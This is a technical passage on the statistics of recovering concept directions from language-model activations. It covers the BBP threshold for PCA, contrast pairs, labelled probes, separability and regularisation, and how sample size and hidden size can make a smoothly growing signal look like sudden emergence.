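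Missing data similarly makes a direction harder to find. Ipsen and Hansen (2019), in *Phase transition in PCA with missing data*, randomly deleted entries from a dataset and found that this acts like a loss of signal strength rather than a loss of samples. If half the entries are missing, PCA therefore needs four times as many samples to reach its threshold, rather than twice as many.

### From statistical physics to statistics

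Physicists knew of this transition before statisticians did. Ipsen and Hansen trace the overlap formula to work by Biehl and Mietzner in 1993, which treated learning a direction from examples as a problem in statistical mechanics. Physicists called the effect "retarded learning" because the learner's estimate has no overlap with the true direction until the number of examples per dimension passes a critical value. *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors* describes the transition as second-order, meaning that the overlap rises continuously from zero.

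*Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning* found a delay even with the best possible cost function for the task, so the delay is not peculiar to PCA. It is caused by a symmetry. Without labels, a direction and its opposite explain the data equally well, and the average of the data contains no information about either. Much of this work used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that relies on unproved assumptions. In *Retarded Learning*, Herschkowitz and Opper later obtained rigorous bounds on the critical number of examples.

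Statisticians came to the problem after seeing large eigenvalues in real data. Johnstone asked whether a few strong directions would increase the other sample eigenvalues. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, worked out exactly how the largest eigenvalue behaves on either side of the threshold. Their theorem covers only complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, so it does not apply to language-model activations, which are real-valued and not Gaussian. They conjectured that the threshold would be the same for real-valued data, and said they had no intuitive explanation for its value.

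Baik and Silverstein extended the threshold to real and non-Gaussian data and to every value of γ. Paul (2007) derived the behaviour of the eigenvectors, which matters most for finding a concept, in *Asymptotics of Sample Eigenstructure for a Large Dimensional Spiked Covariance Model*. Nadler gave a simpler derivation a year later.

### Conventions that change the number

The threshold depends on how a paper measures the strength of a spike. It is √γ when strength means the variance that the concept adds. Baik and Silverstein use the total variance along the direction, including noise, so their threshold is 1 + √γ. Njaradi and colleagues, whose model of pretraining uses PCA, also use the total variance.

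Comparing the strength from one convention with the threshold from the other gives wrong answers. The concept in the worked example has an added variance of 1.64 and a total variance of 2.64. With 1,000 activations, the corresponding thresholds are 2.02 and 3.02, so the concept falls short of both. But someone who compared the total variance of 2.64 with the added-variance threshold, √γ = 2.02, would wrongly conclude that PCA should find it.

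In *Better Together*, Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2026) give a third threshold, √γ(1 + √γ), or 6.1 in the example. To make the calculations tractable, they add the spike directly to the sample covariance of the noise. This leaves out the chance covariances between signal and noise, which help PCA by letting it tilt. They note that the ordinary model behaves similarly but transitions at a different strength.

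Papers also use different notation for the ratio of dimensions to samples. Johnstone uses γ for n/d, the inverse of the aspect ratio used here, and Baik and colleagues write n/d as γ².

### Finite samples blur the transition

The threshold is sharp only in the limit of infinite d and n. Baik and colleagues showed that at finite sizes the top eigenvalue changes gradually over a range of signal strengths, whose width shrinks as n^(−1/3). With 4,096 samples in 4,096 dimensions, their scaling gives a range of roughly 0.1 on either side of a threshold of 1. Halving the width takes eight times as many samples and dimensions. This calculation assumes complex-valued data, although they expected the same scaling for real data.

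The top component of an individual dataset can nevertheless change abruptly. Nadler describes how, as the noise level rises in a dataset of fixed size, the eigenvalue due to the signal and the largest eigenvalue due to noise approach each other and then swap places. The top component then switches to a different eigenvector and suddenly loses its relation to the true direction. The switch happens at different noise levels in different datasets, so a single analysis can show a jump where the average over many datasets is smooth. The signal remains in the data after the switch, and a researcher might still find it in the second component.

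Away from the threshold, the formulas are accurate at realistic sizes. In *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, Grozavescu and Girolami (2026) simulated a two-cloud problem and measured how far they had to amplify the signal before PCA located its direction to within 15°. They tested 11 combinations of 32 to 1,024 dimensions and 4,096 to 262,144 samples. An error of 15° corresponds to an overlap of 0.93, and the overlap formula predicts the ℓ needed to reach it in each case. In their model, ℓ is proportional to the square of the amplification, so the ratio of the predicted ℓ to the square of the measured amplification should be constant. It stays between 0.87 and 0.98, even though γ varies by a factor of 2,000. However, all 11 cases have more samples than dimensions, so they do not test the formula where most probing studies operate.

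Real data fits the theory less consistently. Ipsen and Hansen took five datasets, treated the first principal component of each as the true direction, and added noise until PCA could no longer recover it. Photographs of faces and pictures of clothing followed the theory closely. Images of handwritten digits deviated once many pixels were missing, and a dataset of recipes fitted poorly. They attribute both mismatches to unequal noise, since some pixels never vary and some ingredients occur in only one recipe.

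### Detecting a signal without finding its direction

To judge whether noise alone could have produced a large top eigenvalue, a researcher needs to know how much the largest noise eigenvalue varies between datasets. Johnstone showed that it follows the Tracy–Widom distribution, which is narrow. Before dividing by the number of samples, the largest eigenvalue grows in proportion to d, while its typical deviation grows only as the cube root of d.

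Johnstone applied this test to 162 recordings of a speech sound, each measured at 256 frequencies. Three eigenvalues were obviously large. The fourth, at 3,447, was also far above 1,768, the threshold that noise would exceed only 1% of the time, and the same reasoning extended down to the twelfth. An eigenvalue above the threshold is evidence against noise that is equally strong in every direction, but the test doesn't identify the cause, which could be a concept, some other difference between the recordings, or noise that is stronger in some directions than in others.

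In the worked example with 2,000 activations, the concept's outlier eigenvalue should be near 5.937. With noise alone, the top eigenvalue exceeds 5.927 in 5% of datasets and 5.946 in 1%. So although the concept is above its threshold, and the top component in theory classifies new statements with about 66% accuracy, its eigenvalue would be only borderline evidence that the data contain anything besides noise. The concept would be much easier to confirm by measuring accuracy on held-out labels.

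A dataset can also contain evidence of a concept whose direction nobody can estimate. In the earlier example with 1,000 activations, PCA finds nothing, but the concept still adds 1.64 to the total variance, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues. For pure noise, this total averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 2.9. A test of the total with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the concept about 14% of the time. This is better than guessing and doesn't require knowing the direction, but it does require knowing the noise variance almost exactly. Better tests combine the eigenvalues in other ways. Below the threshold, they also improve on guessing but don't become reliable as d and n grow.

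Estimating the direction is harder than detecting the signal. Lelarge and Miolane found that in the two-cloud model, no method can estimate the direction without labels below the threshold, so a cleverer algorithm than PCA would not help. But *Rigorous Bounds to Retarded Learning*, a comment on Herschkowitz and Opper's paper, shows that learning can begin with fewer examples when the shape of the distribution along the direction carries information beyond its variance.

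### Searching fewer dimensions

The threshold depends on the number of dimensions PCA searches. If a researcher knows in advance that the concept direction lies in a particular k-dimensional subspace, projecting the activations onto it removes the noise outside that subspace and lowers the threshold to √(k/n). With 1,000 activations and k = 100, the threshold falls from 2.02 to 0.32. The concept with ℓ = 1.64 is then easy to find, with a predicted overlap of 0.91.

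Johnstone and Lu (2009), in *Sparse Principal Components Analysis*, recommend reducing the dimension before searching for a direction without labels. They suggest working in a basis where the signal is sparse, meaning a few coordinates carry most of it. For a concept in a language model, the researcher would have to know or find such a basis.

The subspace has to come from a source other than the small dataset itself. Keeping the top 100 principal components of those 1,000 activations would not help, because running PCA again on the reduced data returns the same 100 components in the same order. Components computed from a much larger set of unlabelled text could work, if the concept varies enough in that text.

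Searching for two clusters instead of high variance is also risky. Grozavescu and Girolami looked for directions with low kurtosis, a measure that reaches its minimum when the points form two tight, equal groups. They proved that if n is even and at least n − 1 dimensions contain only noise, some direction within those dimensions splits the n samples perfectly into two such groups. When d is greater than n, two clean clusters in a plot are therefore weak evidence for a concept if the researcher searched for them. Checking the direction on held-out data exposes the error but does not find the right direction. Restricting the search to the true subspace removes the noise-only directions.

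### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two inputs that differ in the concept and little else. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built such pairs by giving each yes-or-no question both answers, "Yes" and "No". One of the two answers is true, and the method doesn't require knowing which. To remove the constant difference between the two words, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". Then they took the difference within each pair and ran PCA on the differences.

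In the two-cloud model, pairing helps even if the noise in the two versions is independent. The difference between the two versions contains twice the signal, √ℓ from each side, so its variance along the concept direction is 4ℓ. The noise variance only doubles. The signal strength within pairs is therefore 2ℓ, but there are half as many differences as activations, so the aspect ratio doubles too. The condition 2ℓ > √(2γ) becomes

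ℓ > √(γ/2)

Pairing thus lowers the threshold by a factor of √2. In the worked example, arranging the 1,000 activations as 500 pairs lowers the threshold from 2.02 to 1.43. The concept with ℓ = 1.64 becomes detectable, though the predicted overlap is only 0.07.

Real pairs should do better than this because whatever the two versions share cancels in the subtraction. If the remaining noise has correlation ρ within pairs, the threshold is multiplied by a further factor of 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.5, crossing it takes about 95 pairs, compared with 380 when the noise is independent.

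A second measurement of the same concept can also help. Swain and colleagues showed that combining two sets of variables that share a signal reveals the signal earlier than analysing each set alone. In the ordinary spiked model, two sets of equal size and strength with independent noise again lower the threshold by a factor of √2. Activations from two layers of a language model might serve as the two sets, but each layer passes much of its content to the next, so their noise is unlikely to be independent and the gain would be smaller.

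If a researcher always subtracts the false version from the true one, the average of the differences is the difference-in-means direction, which depends on the labels. PCA without centring doesn't use the order of subtraction, since reversing the sign of a difference leaves its contribution to the covariance unchanged. The BBP threshold therefore still applies, even though the labels were available. Centring the ordered differences first removes the concept itself, because it subtracts their average.

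With Vicidomini's 250 pairs, the threshold for pair differences in the three Qwen models rises from 1.9 to 2.9 as the hidden size grows from 896 to 2,048. The direction still became more accurate, so if the noise was the same in each model, the signal within pairs must also have grown.

Burns and colleagues compared the top component of the differences with logistic regression trained on labels, which they treated as a ceiling. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the top component was right 70.1% of the time and logistic regression 83.7%. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, the scores were 60.8% and 78.1%. A threshold effect could produce this gap, because PCA would recover the direction only partly or not at all on datasets where the signal is weak. A stronger direction unrelated to truth could also produce it, and more pairs would not fix that. Burns and colleagues scored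 each direction found without labels using whichever assignment of "true" and "false" gave the higher accuracy, so even a useless direction would average slightly above 50%.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" varied the number of pairs for its main method, contrast-consistent search. The method often did well with very few pairs and sometimes with only one, though results differed widely between datasets. Under the equal-noise model, so few pairs would not be enough for a concept of moderate strength. With ℓ = 1.64 and 4,096 dimensions, the difference within a single pair has an overlap of less than 0.001 with the concept direction, which gives an accuracy of about 51%. Where one pair was enough, either the truth signal was very strong or most of the noise lay in far fewer directions than the model assumes.

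## Do probes trained on labels have the same threshold?

Probes trained on labels have no sharp threshold. A direction computed from labelled activations starts to align with the true direction as soon as there is any signal, and its accuracy on new statements rises smoothly as the signal gets stronger. A labelled probe can still do badly if it has too few examples, but its accuracy falls gradually.

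### The difference in means

Take the two-cloud model again, with n/2 true statements and n/2 false ones. The average of the true activations misses the centre of its cloud by a random error with variance 2/n in each direction, and so does the average of the false ones. Subtracting one average from the other gives the vector between the two centres, plus an error with variance 4/n in each of the d directions. The squared length of the signal is Δ² = 4ℓ. The squared length of the error is close to 4d/n = 4γ, and nearly all of it lies at right angles to the signal. The overlap with the concept direction is therefore

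ℓ / (ℓ + γ)

Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) derived the mean and covariance of this vector for classes of any size and with any noise in *Concept Activation Vectors*. Their result implies that the overlap has the same form for a rare concept if ℓ is the variance the concept adds, p(1 − p)Δ².

To classify a new statement, the probe projects its activation onto the estimated direction and cuts halfway between the classes. Along the true direction each centre lies √ℓ from the midpoint. Along the estimated direction that distance shrinks by the cosine of the angle between the two, which is the square root of the overlap, while the noise still has a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy on held-out statements is then

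Φ(ℓ / √(ℓ + γ))

Lelarge and Miolane obtained the same formula by averaging labelled points, and proved that no method does better in this model when d and n are large. With unlimited data, γ falls to zero and the formula gives the ideal accuracy, Φ(√ℓ).

The overlap for PCA can be rewritten as a product of two factors:

ℓ / (ℓ + γ) × (1 − γ/ℓ²)

The left factor is the overlap of the labelled direction. The right factor creates the BBP threshold because it reaches zero at ℓ = √γ, and using labels removes only this factor.

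In the worked example from the previous section, with 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 activations and ℓ = 1.64, PCA fails to find the concept direction. The difference in means has an overlap of 0.29 and classifies about 75% of new statements correctly, compared with an ideal of 90%. The table gives theoretical values for the same concept at other sample sizes.

| Activations | Overlap with labels | Accuracy with labels | Accuracy of PCA |
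|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.04 | 60% | 50% |
| 300 | 0.11 | 66% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 75% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 0.45 | 80% | 66% |
| 4,000 | 0.62 | 84% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 87% | 85% |
| 40,000 | 0.94 | 89% | 89% |

Three hundred labelled activations give as good a direction as 2,000 unlabelled ones. By 40,000 the labels hardly matter.

Labels help so much because they give the sign of the concept in each activation. If a researcher measures all n activations from the midpoint and flips the sign of those labeled false, the concept points the same way in all of them, and averaging cancels the noise but not the concept. Without labels, the researcher doesn't know which activations to flip, but could guess a direction, score each activation by its position along it, and use the scores in place of labels to get a new guess. Each round multiplies the overlap between the guess and the concept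 by about ℓ²/γ, provided that the overlap is small, each round uses fresh activations, and the researcher subtracts the part of the result that repeats the previous guess. The guesses therefore improve from round to round when ℓ is above √γ and decay into noise when it is below.

Below the threshold, unlabelled activations add little, even when some labels are available. Lelarge and Miolane found that in this range, the best method using both labelled and unlabelled data barely beats using the labelled data alone. Unlabelled data help most near the threshold.

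### Three sample sizes

The number of activations needed to "find" a concept depends on whether "find" means detecting that two classes differ or learning the direction in which they differ, which is much harder.

A researcher can test for a difference between the two classes by multiplying the squared distance between their averages by n/4. If there is no concept, the result is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). A concept raises the mean by nℓ, which equals one standard deviation when n = √(2d)/ℓ. Detection starts to be possible at roughly this value of n. An overlap of one half requires γ = ℓ, or n = d/ℓ, and PCA starts to find the direction at n = d/ℓ².

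The numbers below are for d = 4,096 and a concept with ℓ = 0.5, which an ideal classifier would identify 76% of the time.

| What becomes possible | Activations needed | For ℓ = 0.5 | Accuracy with labels at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting that the class means differ | √(2d)/ℓ | 180 | 54% |
| Overlap of one half, with labels | d/ℓ | 8,200 | 69% |
| PCA begins to find the direction | d/ℓ² | 16,400 | 72% |

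With 180 activations, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the concept only about a quarter of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time takes about 600 activations, which is still less than a tenth of the number needed to estimate a decent direction.

The last two rows slightly understate the advantage of labels, because PCA's overlap only starts to rise above zero at 16,400 activations. PCA needs about 41,000 to reach an overlap of one half, five times as many as the difference in means. For concepts stronger than ℓ = 1, the order of the two rows switches. In the example with ℓ = 1.64, PCA's overlap starts to rise at about 1,520 activations, while the labelled overlap reaches one half only at about 2,500. Labels still give a higher overlap at every sample size. At 1,520 activations, the labelled overlap is 0.38 and PCA's is zero.

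The required sample sizes also scale differently with hidden size and signal strength. Doubling the hidden size doubles the number of activations needed to learn a direction, with or without labels, but raises the number needed for detection with labels by only 41%. Halving the signal strength doubles the number needed for learning or detection with labels, and quadruples the number needed for PCA. Small models may have both weak signals and small hidden sizes, so which method's requirement rises most depends on how the two change together.

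### Knowing how readable a concept is before being able to read it

Kong and Valiant (2019) proved a stronger version of the detection result in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*. They showed that a number of labelled examples proportional to √d is enough to estimate how accurate the best linear classifier would be, while learning a good classifier takes a number proportional to d. So over a wide range of sample sizes, a researcher can know that a good probe exists without being able to train it.

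Estimating the best accuracy takes much less information than estimating the direction. A direction consists of d numbers, each of which the researcher has to estimate through noise. The best accuracy depends on one number, the strength of the signal, and the errors in the d coordinates largely average out when added up.

In the two-cloud model, ℓ can be estimated from the inner products of pairs of activations. Each activation is measured from the midpoint, and the inner product (the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products) has its sign flipped if the two labels differ. The noise in one activation is independent of the noise in the other, so on average only the concept contributes, and the expected value is exactly ℓ. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, because for d = 4,096 the noise in its inner product has a standard deviation of about 64. But 1,000 activations form almost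 500,000 pairs, and averaging over all of them gives an estimate of ℓ with a standard error of about 0.12. In the worked example, the estimate would typically fall between 1.52 and 1.76, which puts the ideal accuracy between 89% and 91%. A difference-in-means probe trained on the same 1,000 activations gets 75%.

Kong and Valiant's theorem for classification uses a slightly different model, in which the data form a single Gaussian cloud and the chance of a positive label rises along one direction according to a logistic curve. When the noise is equal in every direction, the error of the estimate is at most a constant times the square root of √d/n. Kong and Valiant also prove that at least about √d examples are needed to tell a strong signal from pure noise, so the requirement cannot be much lower.

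Unequal noise makes the problem harder. If the signal may lie in directions where the data hardly vary, more precise estimates require a number of examples closer to d. That number still grows more slowly than d as long as the weights in the best linear predictor are limited in size. With no limit on those weights or on how unequal the variances are, no method works with substantially fewer than d examples. This could matter for language models, whose activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The method also requires the two classes to be equally common.

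Kong and Valiant tested their method on images of handwritten digits, which violate the theorem's assumptions. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 using 784 pixels. With fewer than 400 images, about half the number of dimensions, the method already gave a reasonable estimate of the best linear classifier's error. With 1,500 images, ordinary logistic regression still failed to generalise, although it classified every training image correctly.

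### When any labels can be separated

A perfect score on 1,500 training images is weak evidence of a signal, because random labels would produce nearly the same score. A linear classifier can almost always fit random labels when the number of examples, n, is at most the number of dimensions, d, and Cover's theorem shows that perfect separation remains likely up to n = 2d. The probability of separation equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 4,096 dimensions, random labels are separable about 98% of the time for 8,000 activations and about 1% of the time for 8,400.

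This transition is sharp and occurs in a labelled method, but it concerns the training data and is unrelated to the BBP threshold. It occurs even when there is no concept. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends Cover's result to labels that depend on the data. A real signal makes the classes easier to separate, so they remain separable in larger samples. In the worked example, the corresponding condition for two clouds implies that the classes are separable up to about 22,000 activations, even though no classifier can label more than 90% of new statements correctly.

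Perfect training accuracy is therefore evidence of a signal only when the number of examples is well above 2d. This limit assumes balanced labels. Candès and Sur calculate that if 90% of the labels are the same, the two classes are likely to be separable without any signal up to about 3.9d examples. A probe can therefore perfectly separate examples of a rare concept without a signal, even in a dataset large enough to rule this out for a concept present in half of the examples.

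Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, observed the effect in an image recognition network. They trained logistic regression probes for 148 concepts, such as "building", "dog" and "car", using 50 images with each concept and 50 without it. The training images were perfectly separable for all 148 concepts, but random splits would have been too, because there were so many more dimensions than images. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on held-out images, which shows a signal because guessing would give 50%.

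A labelled probe's accuracy does not show that the signal it detects is the named concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected images that lacked the concept but that a probe had marked as having it. They then trained a second probe with these false positives in place of the real examples. The second probe averaged 74% on the same test, although it had not seen the concept in training. The two probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. Because a labelled probe has no threshold, it makes some use of every difference between the classes, however weak, including differences in background or wording that happen to accompany the concept.

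### Logistic regression near the transition

The separability transition matters in practice because logistic regression has no finite solution when a direction separates the training data perfectly. The method fits weights to maximize the probability of the observed labels, and doubling weights that separate the data always increases that probability.

Software still returns an answer because it stops after some number of steps. In *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019) analysed the direction that gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method, approaches. This is the direction with the largest margin, meaning the widest gap between the two classes, if the data are separable, and the ordinary logistic solution if they are not. They calculated the test error in both cases for two Gaussian clouds while varying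 the number of features the classifier uses. The error can fall, rise as the data come close to being separable, and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The location of the peak depends on the number of dimensions per example, so a researcher who uses the same dataset on models of increasing hidden size could pass through it.

Linear discriminant analysis can do much worse than the difference in means when n is only slightly larger than d. The method divides out the sample covariance before comparing the class averages, which helps when noise is very unequal and n is large. In the equal-noise model with n above d, this correction multiplies the quantity inside Φ by √(1 − γ), which reaches zero when n equals d. For the worked concept, the difference in means would have an accuracy of 85% with 5,000 activations and 84% with 4,200, while linear discriminant analysis would drop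 from 67% to 56%. A researcher with 4,200 statements could therefore see accuracy fall as hidden sizes approached 4,096, even if every model represented the concept equally strongly.

Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, prevents most of this by restoring a finite solution and smoothing the bump. *The role of regularization in classification of high-dimensional noisy Gaussian mixture* (2020) analyses regularised classifiers on two noisy clouds and finds that in some cases the right penalty gives the best accuracy any method could achieve. Schnoor and colleagues show why a strong penalty can work so well. In ridge regression, which fits the labels by least squares, the direction approaches the difference in means as the penalty grows, which is the optimal direction in the equal-noise model. *Learning Gaussian Mixtures with Generalised Linear Models* (2021) gives more general exact formulas,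 which cover any convex loss and penalty and clusters with unequal noise.

Results on language models show how much the penalty can matter. *RAPTOR* compares several probes on six models and six datasets, using the layer with the best validation accuracy. Logistic regression with a tuned penalty averaged about 3 percentage points more than with a fixed one, and about 4 points more than the difference in means. The gap over the difference in means is a sign that noise in these activations is not equal in every direction, because otherwise averaging would be hard to beat. On HateXplain, a dataset for detecting hate speech, the choice of penalty even reverses the trend with model size:

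| Model | Fixed penalty | Tuned penalty | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.3% | 74.1% | 68.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.1% | 75.2% | 70.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.3% | 75.9% | 70.2% |

With the fixed penalty, the concept seems to become harder to read as models grow, but with the tuned penalty it becomes slightly easier. The difference in means shows the same trend as the tuned penalty. The most likely explanation is that the fixed penalty is too weak for the larger hidden sizes and lets the probe fit more noise, though *RAPTOR* does not test this directly.

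*RAPTOR* also tests whether accuracy depends on n/d, the number of examples per dimension, as the theory predicts. For twelve combinations of model, dataset and layer, it trains probes on six sample sizes and compares their accuracy with a prediction based on the theory. The median correlation is an encouraging 0.90, but each correlation comes from only six points, and *RAPTOR* reports results for the penalty strength at which the predicted and measured rankings agreed best. The hidden size d also stays fixed within each combination, so the results show that accuracy rises with n roughly as predicted, but not that it depends on n/d.

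### Which claims of emergence the BBP threshold affects

The BBP threshold applies to directions that a method finds through variance alone. These include the directions in Marks and Tegmark's PCA plots, the top component that Burns and colleagues took from their contrast pairs, and Vicidomini's directions from unlabelled pairs.

When such a method misses a concept, a labelled probe on the same activations can test whether the threshold is the reason. At the BBP threshold, above which PCA begins to detect the concept, the held-out accuracy of the difference in means depends only on γ: it is 72% at γ = 0.25, 76% at γ = 1 and 79% at γ = 4. It approaches 84% as γ grows but never exceeds it. In the equal-noise model, a concept that the difference in means identifies with more than 84% held-out accuracy must therefore be above the threshold for that sample. If a PCA plot still doesn't show the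 concept, the cause is something else, most likely other features that vary more.

For the number comparisons in LLaMA-2-7B, γ is about 1, so the dividing line is 76% accuracy. If a difference-in-means probe scored 65% on held-out comparisons, that would be consistent with a truth direction too weak for PCA to detect. A score of 90% would mean that PCA had enough data to detect truth, but surface features had pushed truth out of the top two components. Gurnee and Tegmark's results look like the second case, since their probes predicted the locations of places well while the leading components separated the names by type.

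Most of the other studies, including those of semantic roles, places and dates, and evaluation awareness, used labels throughout, so the BBP threshold cannot explain a jump in their results. Too few examples can still lower their scores, and the accuracy formula can be used to estimate roughly how much.

Manek's scores for Gemma 2 fell from the 2B to the 9B model, while the hidden size grew and the training set did not. In the two-cloud model, AUROC is Φ(√2 · ℓ/√(ℓ + γ)). If we treat the 203 pairs as 406 independent examples, the 2B model's score of 0.756 corresponds to ℓ ≈ 1.3. The same signal strength in the 9B model would give 0.72, but the measured score was 0.660. The extra dimensions would thus account for about 0.04 of the fall of 0.10. The remaining 0.06 suggests that the signal was weaker in the 9B model or that the direction transferred less well, though the estimate ignores the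 change of dataset between training and testing and the choice of the best layer.

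## Can a signal that grows smoothly look as if it appears suddenly?

A signal that grows smoothly can look as if it appears suddenly if it grows fast enough with model width and the researcher searches for it without labels. The calculations so far have taken one model and varied the number of activations. If the number of activations is fixed and the model varies instead, the same formulas show that a steady rise in signal strength can look like a jump.

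### Four hypothetical models

Suppose a model family has hidden sizes of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, and a concept's signal strength doubles at each step, from 0.5 to 4. A researcher runs the same 1,000 statements through every model. The signal strengths are hypothetical, and the rest of the table follows from the equal-noise formulas.

| Hidden size d | Signal strength ℓ | Threshold √γ | PCA overlap | PCA accuracy | Accuracy with labels | PCA overlap with 10,000 statements |
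|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.5 | 1.01 | 0 | 50% | 66% | 0.49 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 1.43 | 0 | 50% | 72% | 0.66 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 2.02 | 0 | 50% | 79% | 0.75 |
| 8,192 | 4 | 2.86 | 0.16 | 79% | 87% | 0.79 |

With 1,000 statements, PCA finds nothing in the first three models and a useful direction in the fourth. The difference in means, computed from the same activations, improves steadily across the four models. With 10,000 statements, PCA finds the direction in all four, so the jump disappears. The zero for the third model is the least certain result, because its signal is only about 1% below the threshold and a real dataset would often give a small overlap.

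In this family, doubling the dataset halves the hidden size at which the concept seems to emerge. Since ℓ = d/2,048, the condition ℓ > √(d/n) becomes d > 2,048²/n. The concept therefore appears at a hidden size of about 4,200 with 1,000 statements and about 2,100 with 2,000 statements.

PCA's accuracy also rises steeply just past the threshold. A model in this family with a hidden size of 4,194 would have 50% accuracy, one with 4,400 would have 57%, and one with 5,120 would have 65%. The accuracy curve starts out vertical at the threshold, even though ℓ grows linearly.

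### Wider models are harder to search

The main objection to this account is that a wider model has a higher threshold for the same number of statements. If ℓ were 2 in every model, the PCA overlap with 1,000 statements would be 0.49 at a hidden size of 1,024, 0.24 at 2,048 and zero at 4,096. Accuracy with labels would fall from 87% in the smallest model to 73% in the largest. The researcher would conclude that the concept disappears with scale.

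For a fixed number of statements, the detection threshold grows as √d, where d is the hidden size. The threshold can therefore produce apparent emergence only if the signal strength ℓ grows faster than √d. Each time the hidden size doubles, ℓ must rise by more than 41%. Since ℓ depends on the square of the distance between the class means, that distance must rise by more than 19% in units of noise. The activations must therefore change, but the change can be gradual and quite small at each step.

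Hidden size also grows slowly compared with the number of parameters. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) infer from the Chinchilla family of models that the parameter count grows as about the 2.5th power of hidden size. By this estimate, a model with ten times the parameters has about 2.5 times the hidden size, and its threshold is about 1.6 times as high.

Labelled probes have a milder version of the same problem. When γ is much larger than ℓ, their accuracy depends on ℓ/√γ, so ℓ has to grow about as fast as √d just to keep accuracy constant. When γ is small, almost any growth in ℓ raises accuracy. If accuracy on a small labelled dataset rises with model size, that is therefore also evidence of a growing signal.

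All of this assumes the noise spreads over every dimension. If the noise's effective dimension grows more slowly than the hidden size, the threshold also rises more slowly.

### Why the signal might grow

Signal strength is a ratio, so it grows if the classes move apart or if the noise along each direction shrinks. In the hypothetical family, the concept accounts for about 0.05% of the total variance in each of the four models, but it becomes easier to find because the rest of the variance is spread over more directions.

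Interference between features could have this effect. A feature here is any property of the input that the model represents as a direction, and a model may represent far more features than it has dimensions. This arrangement, called superposition, is possible only if the directions overlap. Every other feature active in a statement then adds a little noise along the concept direction. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/d, so k other active features, each with a variance of 1, add a noise variance of about k/d. If the distance between the class means is c, the signal strength is

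ℓ = c²d/(4k)

With c and k fixed, ℓ grows in proportion to d, which is faster than √d. The hypothetical family has c = 1 and k = 512.

Larger models might also use their width to activate more features at once. If k grew as √d, then ℓ would also grow only as √d, and the signal would grow no faster than the threshold. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that if linear probes are to read every feature accurately on every input, the hidden size must grow as k², apart from logarithmic factors. This makes √d a natural limit for k. If a model always used this full capacity, widening it would not make the signal easier to detect. The theorem concerns the worst case, and the paper does not measure k in any model.

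Liu and colleagues first trained a toy network to compress inputs with many possible features into m dimensions and reconstruct them. When the network represented all the features with overlapping directions, its error fell as about 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies. They then measured overlaps in OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The unembedding matrix has one m-dimensional vector for each token, and the average squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the models' loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the toy network's 1/m.

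These overlaps are between token vectors at the model's output, while a truth direction lies in the middle layers. Even overlaps measured in those layers would not be enough to calculate ℓ, which also depends on how many features are active and how strongly. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) similarly cautions that the measurements do not identify what drives the loss throughout the network.

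The labelled probes that Vicidomini trained on three Qwen2.5 models allow a rough estimate of ℓ for truth. If we treat the 250 pairs as 500 independent statements and each probe as a difference in means, the AUROC formula gives:

| Model | Hidden size | AUROC with labels | Estimated ℓ | PCA threshold for 500 statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 0.762 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.854 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
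| Qwen2.5-3B | 2,048 | 0.882 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The estimated signal grows 2.6-fold while the hidden size d grows 2.3-fold, so the signal grows much faster than √d, which increases only about 1.5-fold. With these estimates, ordinary PCA on the 500 statements would fail to detect the truth direction in the two smaller models and just reach the detection threshold in the largest, so a smooth increase would look like sudden emergence at 3 billion parameters. The larger models also knew more of the facts, which could explain the stronger signal without any weakening of interference. Signals may also weaken as models get larger, as the signal for evaluation awareness may have done in Gemma 2.

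### The arithmetic for the truth datasets

The datasets that Marks and Tegmark used to study truth differ in size by a factor of 90, so their thresholds differ too. The next table applies √(d/n) to five of the datasets, assuming equal noise in every direction. None of its values are measurements.

| Dataset | Statements | Threshold at 7B (d = 4,096) | At 13B (d = 5,120) | At 70B (d = 8,192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
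| Negated Spanish translations | 354 | 3.40 | 3.80 | 4.81 |
| Claims about companies | 1,200 | 1.85 | 2.07 | 2.61 |
| "x is larger than y" | 1,980 | 1.44 | 1.61 | 2.03 |
| Common claims | 4,450 | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.36 |
| Factual recall claims | 31,960 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

An ideal classifier would read a truth direction with ℓ = 3 in the 7B model with 96% accuracy. PCA would find the direction in four of the datasets but miss it in the 354 negated translations. Someone who plotted only those translations could conclude that the model has no truth direction.

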